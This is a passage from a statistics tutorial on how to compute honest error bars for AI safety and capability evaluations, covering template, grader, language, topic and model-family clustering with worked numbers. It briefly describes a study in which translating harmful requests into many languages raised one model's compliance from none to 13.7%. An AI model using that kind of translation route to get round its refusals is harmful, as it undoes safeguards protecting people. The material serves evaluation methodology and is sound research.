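The table shows how an error bar clustered by item behaves in that case, assuming an overall rate of 10%, σI² = 0.03, σT² = 0.0025 and σIT² = 0.0575.

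| Items | Results | Standard error clustered by item (points) | True standard error (points) | Coverage of the 95% interval clustered by item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 81% |
| 500 | 2,500 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 54% |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 30% |
| no limit | no limit | 0 | 2.2 | 0% |

Coverage gets worse as the data grow, because the interval narrows around the average for these five templates, which is not the average for all templates.

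Spreading 2,500 results over 25 templates and 100 items would lower the true standard error from 2.4 to 2.1 points. Giving each of 500 items its own independently chosen template would lower it to 1.3 points with only 500 results, because no two results would share an item or a template. However, if one language model paraphrased all 500 templates, they may be too similar to count as independent.

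As with topics, the template term drops out if the five templates are the only ones that matter. That might be true of a product's fixed system prompt, but it is rarely true of jailbreaks, since attackers can write new ones.

### Sampled words in psychology

Psychologists have long faced this problem because their experiments typically ask many people to respond to the same short list of words. Researchers used to treat the people as a sample and the words as fixed, so a "significant" difference between nouns and verbs might have held only for the nouns and verbs on the list. Gelman (2012), in a mailing list post titled *using words or trials as subjects*, traces the objection to Herbert Clark's 1973 article *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Clark argued that experimenters sample words from a language just as they sample people from a population, so the test should allow for both.

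Clark's remedy combined two ordinary test statistics. F₁ measures the effect against variation between people, and F₂ measures it against variation between words. The combined statistic,

min F′ = F₁F₂/(F₁ + F₂),

is always smaller than either, so it is large only if the effect is consistent across both people and words. Baayen, Davidson and Bates made the case in 2008 for replacing such calculations with a single mixed model that has crossed random effects for people and items. The model above has the same structure, with harmful requests in place of people and templates in place of words.

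### Two-way clustering

The cluster-robust formula also extends to crossed groups. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering*, which appeared as a journal article in 2011, keep the product of two residuals whenever the results share a cluster of either kind. (This is Douglas Miller, not the Miller of the evaluation paper.) The easiest way to compute it is to run the one-way formula three times:

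Var(p̂) = V(item) + V(template) − V(item and template).

The last term groups results that share both an item and a template. It must be subtracted because the first two terms each include those products, so adding the two terms counts those products twice.

In the earlier table of six items in three wordings, the compliance rate is 39%. If we ignore topics, the variance is 0.0087 by item, 0.0391 by wording and 0.0132 by cell, so the two-way variance is 0.0087 + 0.0391 − 0.0132 = 0.0346 and the standard error is 18.6 points. Clustering by item alone gives 9.4 points, which is less than the naive 11.5, because every item appears in every wording. A wording that raises compliance adds the same amount to every item's total, and the formula depends only on how those totals differ, so the effect of wording cancels out.

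Two-way clustering needs many clusters of both kinds. With the usual small-sample corrections, the standard error in the example rises to 23.5 points. The degrees of freedom for the t multiplier are conventionally one fewer than the smaller number of clusters. The example has two degrees of freedom, so the multiplier is 4.30 and the interval is 39% plus or minus 101 points.

Five templates are only slightly better than three. An estimated standard deviation of 5 points from five normally distributed templates is compatible with true values from 3 to 14 points. The t multiplier is 2.78, so even with unlimited items the confidence interval's half-width is about 6 points. The smallest design in Cameron and colleagues' simulations of regression slopes had ten clusters of each kind. In that design, with clustered errors, a test at the 5% level gave a false alarm 12.6% of the time for one of the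 slopes, even with the t multiplier. Increasing one kind to 100 clusters while leaving the other at ten only reduced this to 9.2%.

The subtraction can also produce a negative variance. Cameron and colleagues suggest using the larger of the one-way standard errors when this happens. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2024), in *Jackknife Inference with Two-Way Clustering*, always use the largest of the two-way and the two one-way standard errors, which gives 24.2 points instead of 23.5 in the example. They also replace the variance formula with a jackknife, which leaves out one cluster at a time and measures how much the estimate changes. In simulations with 15 and 12 clusters of very unequal size, their combined method gave a false alarm 5.35% of the time. For a plain percentage with every item in every template, however, the jackknife gives exactly the same results as the corrected one-way formulas.

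Having few templates also limits other methods. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the "pigeonhole bootstrap" works when there are many clusters of each kind. This bootstrap draws items and templates separately, with replacement, and keeps the results for each drawn item-template pair. With five templates it can only resample those five, and it counts the interaction term about three times. *Clustering with Potential Multidimensionality* (2024) finds that the two-way formula can give variances that are too small. *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026) notes that the formula's numerical problems tend to arise when clusters are few, small or unbalanced, and proposes a permutation test instead.

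When an evaluation uses only a few templates, it is better to report the rate for each one and give a confidence interval for those templates alone. Generalizing to other templates requires either testing more of them or taking a value of σT from a similar evaluation that used many.

### The same questions in several languages

Miller's clustering by question, which nearly doubled the standard error on the maths test MGSM, corrects for questions that are hard in every language. But each question appears in all ten languages, so differences between languages cancel out of the formula, as differences between wordings did above, and a model could fail every question in Swahili without increasing the clustered standard error.

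Leaving out the variation between languages is harmless if the target is the average over exactly those ten languages. For a claim about languages in general, that variation could be the largest source of error. At 90% accuracy, the naive standard error is 0.6 points and the clustered one is 1.1. If accuracy varied between languages with a standard deviation of 5 points, the full standard error would be 1.9 points.

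The language of a prompt can greatly change how often a model complies with harmful requests. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, translated 200 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench into 60 languages. They replaced the harmful phrases with placeholders, translated the rest and then filled in the placeholders in the target language. Olmo 3.1 32B complied with none of the original English requests but with 13.7% of the translated ones. The naive 95% interval for no failures in 200 reaches only 1.8%, so the English result alone would not have revealed the problem. Llama 3.3 70B complied less often in translation (5.3%) than in English (13.0%).

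Some of these differences may have other causes. The English figures come from the original prompts, while the translated prompts have new phrases in the blanks. One language model graded all the replies, and it may have graded them more accurately in some languages than in others. Still, the results suggest that English shouldn't be treated as a random draw from the world's languages, since developers do most of their safety training in it. A sensible analysis gives English its own fixed term and each other language a random intercept.

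The dataset also has three templates per request, but these are paraphrases of that request, so they are nested in requests and don't cross them. The effects of peculiar wordings therefore average out over the 200 requests, but the effects of the 60 languages don't, because each language affects all 200.

### How much templates vary

Published results on templates usually give a range, which allows only a rough estimate of σT. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested five safety classifiers (models that label text as safe or unsafe) under seven prompt templates. Between the best and worst template, accuracy varied by 1.0 point for Qwen3Guard-8B and 20.7 points for ShieldGemma-2B. The range of seven draws from a normal distribution averages 2.7 standard deviations, so these ranges imply standard deviations of about 0.4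 and 7.7 points. Averaging over all seven templates would still leave a standard error of 2.9 points for ShieldGemma-2B. But most of the templates used to test each classifier were designed for other classifiers, so they are hardly a random sample of sensible wordings for it.

The three wordings in the Dreadnode study weren't a random sample either, because Kouremetis wrote the harshest one to discourage cheating. Its large effect is better reported separately, because including it in σT would make the error bar very wide without showing that this wording was the reason.

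*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, by Solomon Messing, shows that the measured effect of prompt wording can depend heavily on which templates count as equivalent. On questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, four wordings gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth wording didn't ask for a letter as the answer, so many replies were cut off before reaching one. Scoring these replies as wrong would have raised wording's share to 70%. Messing excluded this template because it no longer measured the same thing. That seems right, but an evaluator should fix such a rule before seeing the scores, so that it can't be used to drop inconvenient templates.

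### Graders as a crossed factor

When several graders mark every reply, the same formula applies, with graders in place of templates. A strict grader lowers or raises the whole score, so the grader variance term, σG²/G, shrinks only with more graders. Disagreement about particular replies is part of the grader-by-item interaction, which shrinks with more items.

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured how much the wording of a grader's instructions changes the results. Six models each answered 400 HarmBench requests once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the replies under 12 differently worded prompts with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful replies ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the prompts, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. The naive standard error for 400 replies at the average rate of 26% is 2.2 points.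 For a claim meant to hold under any reasonable grading prompt, 400 replies graded under one prompt therefore give about as much precision as 24 independent results. GPT-4.1's rates varied far less, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, below its naive standard error of 1.0.

The 12 prompts are themselves clustered. Zhang wrote three versions for each of four combinations of structure and framing, and for DeepSeek V3 the third version gave the highest rate in all four. Treating the three versions as clusters, rather than all 12 prompts as independent, raises the standard error of the average rate from 2.5 to 5.1 points.

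Most of the sensitivity to the grading prompt comes from copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the benchmark. Their rate varied by 39.6 points across the 12 prompts, while no other category's varied by more than 5.4. A crossed model can represent this with an extra term for each combination of topic and grading prompt, but listing the copyright results separately is more informative.

Messing fitted crossed models to larger parts of the evaluation process, using a method from educational testing called generalizability theory. A small pilot crosses items, prompts and graders, and a linear mixed model estimates the variance from each source. A formula then uses these estimates to predict the standard error for any other design. The safety example used 141 replies from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry group MLCommons, with three language models as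 graders. Differences between graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, variation between items within a hazard category for 20.8%, disagreement between graders on particular replies for 16.7%, and grading prompts that affected one grader more than another for 12.4%. The overall effect of prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%.

That last figure seems to contradict Zhang because the two designs measure different things. Zhang's main test used a single grader, so a wording that made only that grader stricter would look like an effect of wording. Messing's model covers three graders and would attribute most of that effect to the combination of wording and grader. The replies also differ, since graders found 94% of those in the AILuminate example safe.

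In Messing's safety and political ideology examples, naive standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected error bars are about two to three times as wide. For the safety replies, using three prompts and three graders instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three graders and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as one of each and reduce the standard error by only another 5%.

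Messing also tested coverage on 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two replies. The target was the average verdict of three graders under five prompts. Naive intervals based on one grader and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons but only 78% with 2,000. The corrected intervals stayed at or above 95%. Their coverage is often too high because they allow for new graders and prompts, while the target was an average over those fixed graders and prompts.

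The evidence that graders matter is convincing, but the exact shares are uncertain. If grader effects are normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from three graders has a 95% confidence interval from about half the estimate to six times it. The combined share of the grader terms was 73% with all three graders and between 68% and 83% when one was left out. The share therefore doesn't depend heavily on any one of these three, but this check can't show how a fourth grader would change it.

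### A ceiling that more items can't raise

A grader who is equally strict with every model doesn't affect a comparison between models. What remains is favouritism, where a grader is more generous to one model than to another. *Ask Which, Not How Good*, by Atul Anand, measured it with about 350,000 judgments of 42 systems (14 models with three prompt setups each), mostly on a quality scale from 0 to 5. The outcome is a reliability coefficient, the share of the variance in observed scores that reflects real differences between systems. With one grader and unlimited items, it approaches

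σS²/(σS² + σSG²),

where σS² is the variance between systems and σSG² is the variance from favouritism. More items can't raise this ceiling, because a biased grader brings the same bias to every item.

On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the ceiling was 0.60 with all nine graders and 0.80 with only the six current ones. The nine included a deliberately weak grader, so 0.80 is the fairer estimate. When graders chose the better of two replies instead of giving scores, the ceiling rose to 0.99, which is almost no limit. But this method had its own bias, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first.

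Anand also found that resampling only the items makes the interval 1.3 to 2.8 times too narrow. These figures concern the quality of replies, so they don't directly give the ceiling for yes-or-no verdicts on harm, but the same algebra applies. If one grader is lenient towards models that write in its own style, adding a thousand prompts won't help detect it. Open-weight graders from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as graders from the same family, so three graders from one developer count as fewer than three independent graders.

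### AISI's model of automated graders

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from AISI, compares AI models with a regression that can include terms for the grader, the item, the model and combinations of these. In a version with several human and automated graders, each grader's strictness comes from a distribution for its type, so the estimates shrink towards the average for that type, much as topic estimates shrink towards theirs.

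The main benefit of the regression is that it separates consistent strictness from erratic grading. In one example, a standard measure of agreement between graders was below zero, which on its own would suggest that the grades were useless. The regression showed that the humans gave higher scores throughout, and agreement was much better once the researchers removed each grader's average shift. An evaluator can correct a constant shift by comparing the grader with humans on a sample of replies, but erratic grading requires a better grader. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a summary of the paper, lists favouritism towards the grader's own model family and towards longer answers among the biases the method can test for.

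The paper's examples use only simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but don't show how large these effects are in practice. With three graders of each type, the prior for the spread between graders would also strongly influence the results, as it does when there are few topics.

Even one grader can create clusters if it marks many replies in a single batch. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) models each yes-or-no rating with a random intercept for the batch, an effect of the preceding items and a separate effect at the start of the batch. Grading each reply in a separate call avoids the problem but costs more.

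Sometimes graders differ so much that a variance is the wrong summary of their disagreement. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, attacks written in less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when graded by keyword matching and 2.7% of the time when graded by a language model with a detailed scoring guide. Keyword matching typically counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, even if the reply is useless. Because the two methods have different definitions of success, averaging their results would not give a meaningful success rate.

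### Prompts that belong to two topics

A request for malware that steals bank logins belongs to both the malware and fraud topics. Assigning it only to malware treats it as independent of every fraud prompt. Merging the two topics is safer, but if malware also overlaps with hacking, and hacking with espionage, the merged cluster may contain half the benchmark.

The rule behind two-way clustering offers a way round this. The evaluator keeps the product of two residuals whenever the prompts share at least one topic:

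SE² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σₖ sᵢₖuᵢuₖ,

where sᵢₖ is 1 if prompts i and k share a topic, or are the same prompt, and 0 otherwise. Each pair counts once, however many topics it shares. Like the two-way formula, this can give a negative variance.

A multiple-membership model instead divides each prompt between its topics. Browne, Goldstein and Rasbash set out the general version in 2001, and a standard use is for pupils who have attended more than one school. For prompt i, the log-odds are

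β₀ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ,

where bⱼ is topic j's shift and the weights wᵢⱼ add up to 1. The bank-login prompt would get half of malware's shift and half of fraud's. In the R package brms, the term is `(1 | mm(topic1, topic2))`, which uses equal weights by default.

Averaging the shifts is a strong assumption, because it implies that prompts with two equally weighted topics vary less than prompts with one. With σ = 0.99, as in the running example, the averaged shifts have a standard deviation of only 0.70. But a model that always refuses malware requests will probably also refuse a request that involves both malware and fraud, even if it rarely refuses requests about fraud alone. In that case, the stricter topic determines the response. Adding a fixed term for prompts with two topics is a simple way to check whether their rate differs from the one predicted by averaging.

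Broad labels cause problems for both methods. If every prompt has the label "illegal activity" as well as a specific topic, a multiple-membership model can't distinguish that label's shift from β₀. The sharing formula fails more dangerously, because every pair of prompts now shares a label, which makes the residual products sum to zero and gives a standard error of zero. An evaluator should remove any label that applies to every prompt before using either method, and be wary of labels that apply to most prompts.

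## Comparing models, and models from the same family

Evaluators often want to know whether one model is safer than another. If both models answer the same prompts, a topic that is hard for both raises both failure rates, and the shared part of the increase cancels in the difference. The uncertainty in the difference then depends on how much the gap between the models varies from topic to topic. For claims about models in general, such as "larger models comply less often", the models themselves are a sample, and models that share training data or an ancestor are not independent observations.

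### What cancels when two models answer the same prompts

Call the model in the running example A. It complied with 50 of 500 prompts. Suppose that model B complies with 75 of the same prompts, 20 of which A also complied with. B alone then complies with 55 prompts and A alone with 30, and B's rate is 5 points higher. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the difference on each prompt, d, which is B's result minus A's and so equals 1, 0 or −1:

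SE² = Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / [n(n − 1)].

The same figure follows from the two models' separate standard errors and the correlation r between their results:

SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B.

In this example r is 0.23, and pairing lowers the standard error from 2.1 points to 1.8. When the two standard errors are equal, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example with that correlation gives a reduction of only a third, but this is a slip in the arithmetic.)

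Pairing also removes differences between topics. In a linear model, a topic's random intercept adds the same amount to A's rate and B's rate, so subtraction removes it, however much the topics differ. But the gap itself can vary. B's developer may have trained it to refuse malware requests and done little about fraud. If the gap has a standard deviation of τd across topics, and d has a variance of v among prompts on one topic, then with J topics of m prompts

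Var(d̄) = τd²/J + v/(Jm).

If the gap varies by 8 points across 20 topics, the standard error is at least 8/√20, or 1.8 points, even with unlimited prompts. With 25 prompts per topic it is 2.5 points. Miller's paired and clustered formula covers both parts of this variance, because it is the earlier cluster-robust formula with differences in place of results:

SE² = (1/n²) Σⱼ [Σᵢ (dᵢⱼ − d̄)]².

The table compares four calculations for the 5-point gap. It assumes that B's results have the same correlation within topics as A's, 0.09.

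| Calculation | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, ignoring topics | 2.1 | 0.9 to 9.1 |
| Paired, ignoring topics | 1.8 | 1.4 to 8.6 |
| Unpaired, clustered by topic | 3.7 | −2.8 to 12.8 |
| Paired and clustered by topic | 2.5 | −0.3 to 10.3 |

Only the last row is appropriate for a claim about new topics, and it does not show which model is safer. If the 20 topics are the complete list, variation in the gap across topics is not sampling error, so the standard error is again about 1.8 points.

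### The case for random slopes, and their cost

In a logistic model, a random slope lets the gap vary by topic. With x = −½ for model A and ½ for model B, the log-odds for prompt i on topic j are

β₀ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ + (β₁ + sⱼ)x,

where β₁ is the average gap in log-odds and sⱼ is topic j's departure from it. In lme4, the formula is `harmful ~ x + (1 + x | topic) + (1 | topic:item)`. Leaving out sⱼ assumes that the gap in log-odds is the same on every topic. The gap in percentage points would still vary, because adding one to the log-odds raises a rate of 3% to about 8% but a rate of 36% to about 60%.

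Psychologists have argued for years about when to include such slopes. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, recommend the "maximal" model, which includes every random effect that the design justifies. If every participant sees both conditions, the effect of the condition may differ between participants. A random intercept accounts for some participants responding faster than others, but without a random slope the analysis treats one participant's many responses as independent evidence about the effect. *Specifying the Random Effect Structure in Linear Mixed Effect Models*, a later review, reports that maximal models performed well in Barr and colleagues' simulations on both false alarms and power (the chance of detecting a real effect).

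In *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) reply that unnecessary slopes reduce power. They simulated reaction times for 50 people and 20 items in two conditions, with a true effect of 25 milliseconds. When the effect was the same for every person and item, the maximal model detected it 36.4% of the time and the intercept-only model 45.5%. The maximal model's false-alarm rate was 3.0%, below the intended 5%. They suggest starting with the maximal model and dropping terms that the data don't support, using a lenient threshold of p = 0.2 so that real slopes are less likely to be dropped.

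Their settings can also be used to calculate how often the opposite mistake, leaving out a needed slope, would cause a false alarm. With the largest slopes they simulated, which had a standard deviation of 120 milliseconds across both people and items, an intercept-only model would give a false alarm about 43% of the time. That is much worse than losing nine points of power, so an evaluator who wants to generalize to new topics should include the slope unless there is good evidence that the gap is stable.

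Maximal models become impractical with many AI models. Letting k effects vary by topic requires k variances and k(k − 1)/2 correlations, so six AI models need 21 parameters. A simpler option is to add one random intercept for each combination of topic and AI model, `(1 | topic:model)`. This adds only one variance but assumes that all the AI models vary equally across topics.

Current research on language models follows both traditions. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) starts from the maximal structure, removes terms until the fit is no longer singular, and simplifies further with AIC, a score that balances fit against complexity. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), a study of translation by language models, tried twice to let its effects vary between models. Both fits were singular, so it reports a version with only an intercept for each model. That version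 assumes that the effects are the same in every model, but a singular fit doesn't prove that they are.

### Six models on MMLU-Pro

Mandujano Reyes applied a linear mixed model to real answers from six open language models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. The models answered the same 1,497 questions from 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, and scored between 23.8% and 29.1%. The first version of the analysis had only a random intercept for each subject, and its standard error for the difference between two models was 1.57 points, close to the unpaired figure. Adding an intercept for each question reduced this to 1.30 points, compared with 1.28 from paired tests.

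The subject intercept helped little because it cancels in the difference. The question intercept matters because, without it, differences in question difficulty stay in the residual and look like random noise in each model's answers. Comparing the paired and unpaired errors suggests that two models' results on the same question were correlated at about 0.37.

Six models make 15 pairs, and testing them all makes a false alarm more likely. In one of Mandujano Reyes's simulations, with four equally good models and six uncorrected tests, at least one test gave a false alarm 19% of the time. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, reduced this to 4.2%. On the real data, five of the 15 differences were significant before correction and three after it. Only two of those three were also significant in the mixed model, where the third had a p-value of 0.0034,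 just above the corrected threshold of 0.0033.

None of these calculations lets the gap between two models vary by subject. The mixed model has no subject-by-model term, and the paired tests treat the 1,497 differences as independent. The results therefore apply to new questions from the same 14 subjects and could understate the uncertainty for other subjects.

*Resolution Diagnostics*, the earlier study of paired comparisons on MMLU-Pro, reports a median correlation of 0.001 and a maximum of 0.036. With about 107 questions per subject, the median would raise the standard error by only 5%. The maximum would raise it from 1.3 to 2.8 points, and then even the 5.3-point gap between the best and worst models would not be significant. The omission is probably harmless for most pairs, but it could badly affect a pair with contrasting strengths. Applying Miller's paired and clustered formula would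 show which pairs are affected.

### When the models are the sample

The six models come from three families. The best and worst are Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, its fine-tune (a copy that has had further training). This shared ancestry doesn't matter for a comparison of these six models, but it matters a lot for a claim that chat training lowers accuracy. Qwen contributed no base model, so only two families provide evidence on that claim, and their results conflict. Both Mistral chat models scored below the Mistral base model, but the Yi chat model scored above its base model.

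Suppose an evaluator has failure rates for 12 models, four from each of three developers, and wants to estimate the average for models of this kind. Suppose also that the developers' averages have a standard deviation of 6 points, and that models from one developer have a standard deviation of 4 points around that developer's average. The standard error of the overall average is √(36/3 + 16/12), or 3.7 points, whereas treating the 12 models as independent would give 2.1 points. The 12 models therefore give about as precise an estimate as four independent ones. With only three developers, the t multiplier is 4.30, and the 95% interval extends almost 16 points either side of the average.

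The effect of family on a trend depends on whether the predictor varies within families or only between them. If each family includes small and large models, a family's overall level cancels when the evaluator compares sizes within it, just as a topic's level cancels when comparing two models. Size may still matter more in some families than in others, so the analysis needs a random slope. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual tests, gives each family its own intercept and its own slope for the logarithm of model size, along with random intercepts for languages and questions.

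If a predictor, such as the developer, is the same for a whole family, the effects that the family's models share don't cancel, and the number of families limits the precision. *RefusalBench* estimates how Anthropic's models differ from others in refusing biology prompts. Its standard errors are clustered by prompt and don't show how the estimate would change with Anthropic's next models, so the result describes the models tested, not a lasting tendency of Anthropic's models.

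### How much models' errors overlap

Several studies have measured whether models fail on the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It used multiple-choice answers from 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. The average was 42% on Hugging Face, where random choice would give 13%, and 60% on HELM, where it would give 33%. The paper then used a regression to estimate the separate effect of sharing a developer.

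In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) correlated the right-or-wrong results of 15 recent models from nine families, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) correlated the accuracy of 17 models that answer questions about images.

| Data | Measure | Different families | Same family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | Same wrong answer | 0.40 | 0.46 |
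| Kim and colleagues, HELM | Same wrong answer | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Chen, mixed questions | Correlation of results | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | Correlation of results | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Bugaud, image questions | Correlation of accuracy | 0.53 | 0.67 |

In the rows for Kim and colleagues, "same family" means that both models come from the same company, and the figures are for two models of average accuracy. Sharing a base architecture adds another 0.08 on the Hugging Face data.

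Errors are more strongly correlated between models from the same family than between models from different families, but the difference is small compared with the correlation across families. Bugaud emphasizes family structure and calculates that the 17 models are equivalent to only 2.9 independent voters. But the same calculation would give 3.1 if every pair had the cross-family correlation of 0.53, so nearly all of the reduction from 17 comes from errors that models share across families.

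The within-family figures are also fragile. Chen's set has nine within-family pairs, three each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Bugaud's has 15, ten of them between Qwen2.5-VL variants, some of which are fine-tunes of the same model. Bugaud reports a p-value below 0.001 for the difference between same-family and other pairs, but the test treats all 136 pairs as independent, and each model appears in 16 of them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found no distinguishable difference between the two kinds of pairs.

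Models from different developers seem to make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance, so their similarity measure subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They grouped the models by accuracy, compared only models from different developers so that copying within a developer would not distort the result, and found more similar mistakes in the more accurate groups. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more on errors.

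Some very high correlations partly reflect how a study defines error. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three developers had an average correlation of 0.77. Each error is the gap between a forecast and the outcome, so a surprising event gives every forecaster a large error in the same direction. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applied the design effect to five models that each labelled software packages, and concluded that the five were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations. That calculation counts all agreement as dependence, including agreement on correct labels.

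For a failure rate, most of this shared error is item difficulty, which a crossed model accounts for with a random intercept for each item. The small excess within families would need a further term for each combination of family and item. Neither quantity measures how similar the overall failure rates are within a family, and that similarity determines the precision of a trend across models. Two models from the same family can fail on many of the same questions even if one fails twice as often as the other. These studies all concern ability, and family effects could easily be larger for refusals because developers choose what their models refuse.

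### Contributors and architectures on a leaderboard

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, come closer to measuring that similarity. They analysed the scores of more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Many entries were fine-tunes, merges (models made by combining the weights of others) or quantizations (compressed copies) of a few base models. They call this pseudo-replication and warn that it makes results look more precise than they are.

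Their crossed random-effects model splits the variance in scores among architecture, benchmark, contributor and deployment type (for example, chat model or merge). Contributor accounts for 8.6% of the variance and architecture for 4.2%. "Contributor" is a grouping from the leaderboard's metadata that mixes the source of a submission with its availability and documentation, so it is only a rough stand-in for the developer.

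These percentages look small partly because 43% of the variance comes from differences in benchmark difficulty, which are irrelevant to how alike two models are. The correlations below leave out that variance and are based on the sum of the published components that two models would share.

| What two models share | Correlation of their scores on one benchmark |
|---|---|
| Architecture | 0.12 |
| Contributor | 0.22 |
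| Architecture and contributor | 0.44 |
| Architecture, contributor and deployment type | 0.74 |

Ten models of the last kind would provide about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. The estimates in the lower rows are uncertain because most combinations of the four factors have few or no entries, and Hardy and colleagues treat their estimates for such combinations as descriptive. Model size may also explain part of the similarity, if a contributor's models tend to be about equally large.

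The effect of model size varies a great deal. Hardy and colleagues gave every grouping a random slope for the logarithm of model size, and the slopes had a combined standard deviation of about 94% of the average effect. If all of that variation were between families, a study of eight families could estimate the average effect no more precisely than plus or minus 79% of its value. The trend was much more consistent for a general ability factor extracted from all six benchmarks, so some of the variation comes from the individual benchmarks.

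### Why one intercept per family is a rough fit

A random intercept for each family is better than treating all models as independent, but its assumptions fit language models poorly. There are few major developers, so the estimated variance between them is unreliable for the reasons given earlier for topics. They are also not a random sample, because evaluators test the models that are available, and popular open models have far more descendants than others.

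The intercept also gives every pair of models from the same family the same correlation. Two fine-tunes of one base model may be nearly identical, while two generations from the same developer may differ in data, architecture and safety training. In Kim and colleagues' data, two related Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong, far more often than having the same developer would alone predict.

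A model can also descend from several others. A merged model inherits from every model in the merge, and a distilled model learns from the outputs of another model, possibly one from a different developer. A multiple-membership term, like the one for prompts with two topics, can assign a merged model to all its parents with a weight for each, but the evaluator has to know the parents and choose the weights. Even unrelated developers may train on much of the same web text, and family labels don't record this overlap.

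### Methods from biology

Biologists have the same problem when they compare species. Ten species of mouse and ten of whale don't provide 20 independent confirmations that large animals live longer, because the mice inherited their small size from a common ancestor. Joseph Felsenstein described the problem and a solution in 1985. This approach, known as phylogenetic comparative methods, replaces the family label with an evolutionary tree. In the simplest version, a trait drifts at random along the branches, and the covariance between two species' trait values is proportional to the length of the path they share from the root.

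Suppose an evaluator tests a developer's older model and two fine-tunes of its newer one. The fine-tunes have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and 0.5 with the older model. When estimating an average across many families, a family intercept gives all three models the same weight. Using the tree instead gives the older model 1.8 times the weight of each fine-tune, because the fine-tunes provide largely the same information. A regression can use the same covariances to estimate a trend with standard errors that reflect the tree.

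Linguists have moved from family labels to trees for similar reasons. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that random intercepts for language families capture only part of what related languages share, because they ignore the structure inside each family. It also explains that the trees can't link separate families, because linguists build them from words with a common origin, which by definition exist only within one family. The same limit would apply to language models.

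*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) built family trees for 111 open and 45 closed language models. It treated each prompt as a gene and the next piece of text a model produced as the model's variant of that gene. Each model completed each of 128 short prompts 32 times, and the more often two models produced the same continuation, the closer they were judged to be. A standard algorithm from genetics turned these distances into a tree. For five Mistral descendants with known histories, the tree from mathematical prompts matched the true one exactly, while the tree from coding prompts had the right branches but the wrong root. In the full set, most models clustered with their own families.

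The method has limits that matter for error bars. A base model like Mistral 7B is often in the sample with its descendants, and the algorithm places them all at the tips of the tree, whereas a biological tree puts living species at the tips and their extinct ancestors at the forks. A tree also can't represent a model with two parents, which needs a network, and Yax and colleagues leave merged models to future work. Similar outputs may also come from shared data or from capable models converging on the same answers, so similarity doesn't prove descent.

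Yax and colleagues used the distances to predict benchmark scores, not to correct standard errors. Because scores are correlated within families, they predicted each family's scores with a model fitted only to the other families. The predicted and true scores had an average correlation of 0.68, which suggests that the distances contain information about performance. The next step would be to use them as covariances in a regression. Biologists often multiply the covariances between species by a factor λ, estimated from the data, where λ = 0 means ancestry has no effect on the trait. A safety evaluation with 15 or 20 models would estimate λ poorly, so it should report the trend under several values of λ.

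A simpler analysis, which needs no tree, can test whether larger models comply less often. The evaluator calculates the change in compliance from a small to a large model in each family and treats those changes as the data. With six families there are six changes, so the t multiplier for a 95% confidence interval is 2.57, however many models each family contains. This analysis still assumes that the families are independent, so if one developer distilled its models from another's, the two families should count as one.

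## When the clusters are unknown

Every correction so far requires knowing which results belong to the same cluster, but many published results don't include that information. A safety report may give only a count, such as 50 harmful replies to 500 prompts, or a file with one 0 or 1 per prompt and no record of each prompt's topic, template or author.

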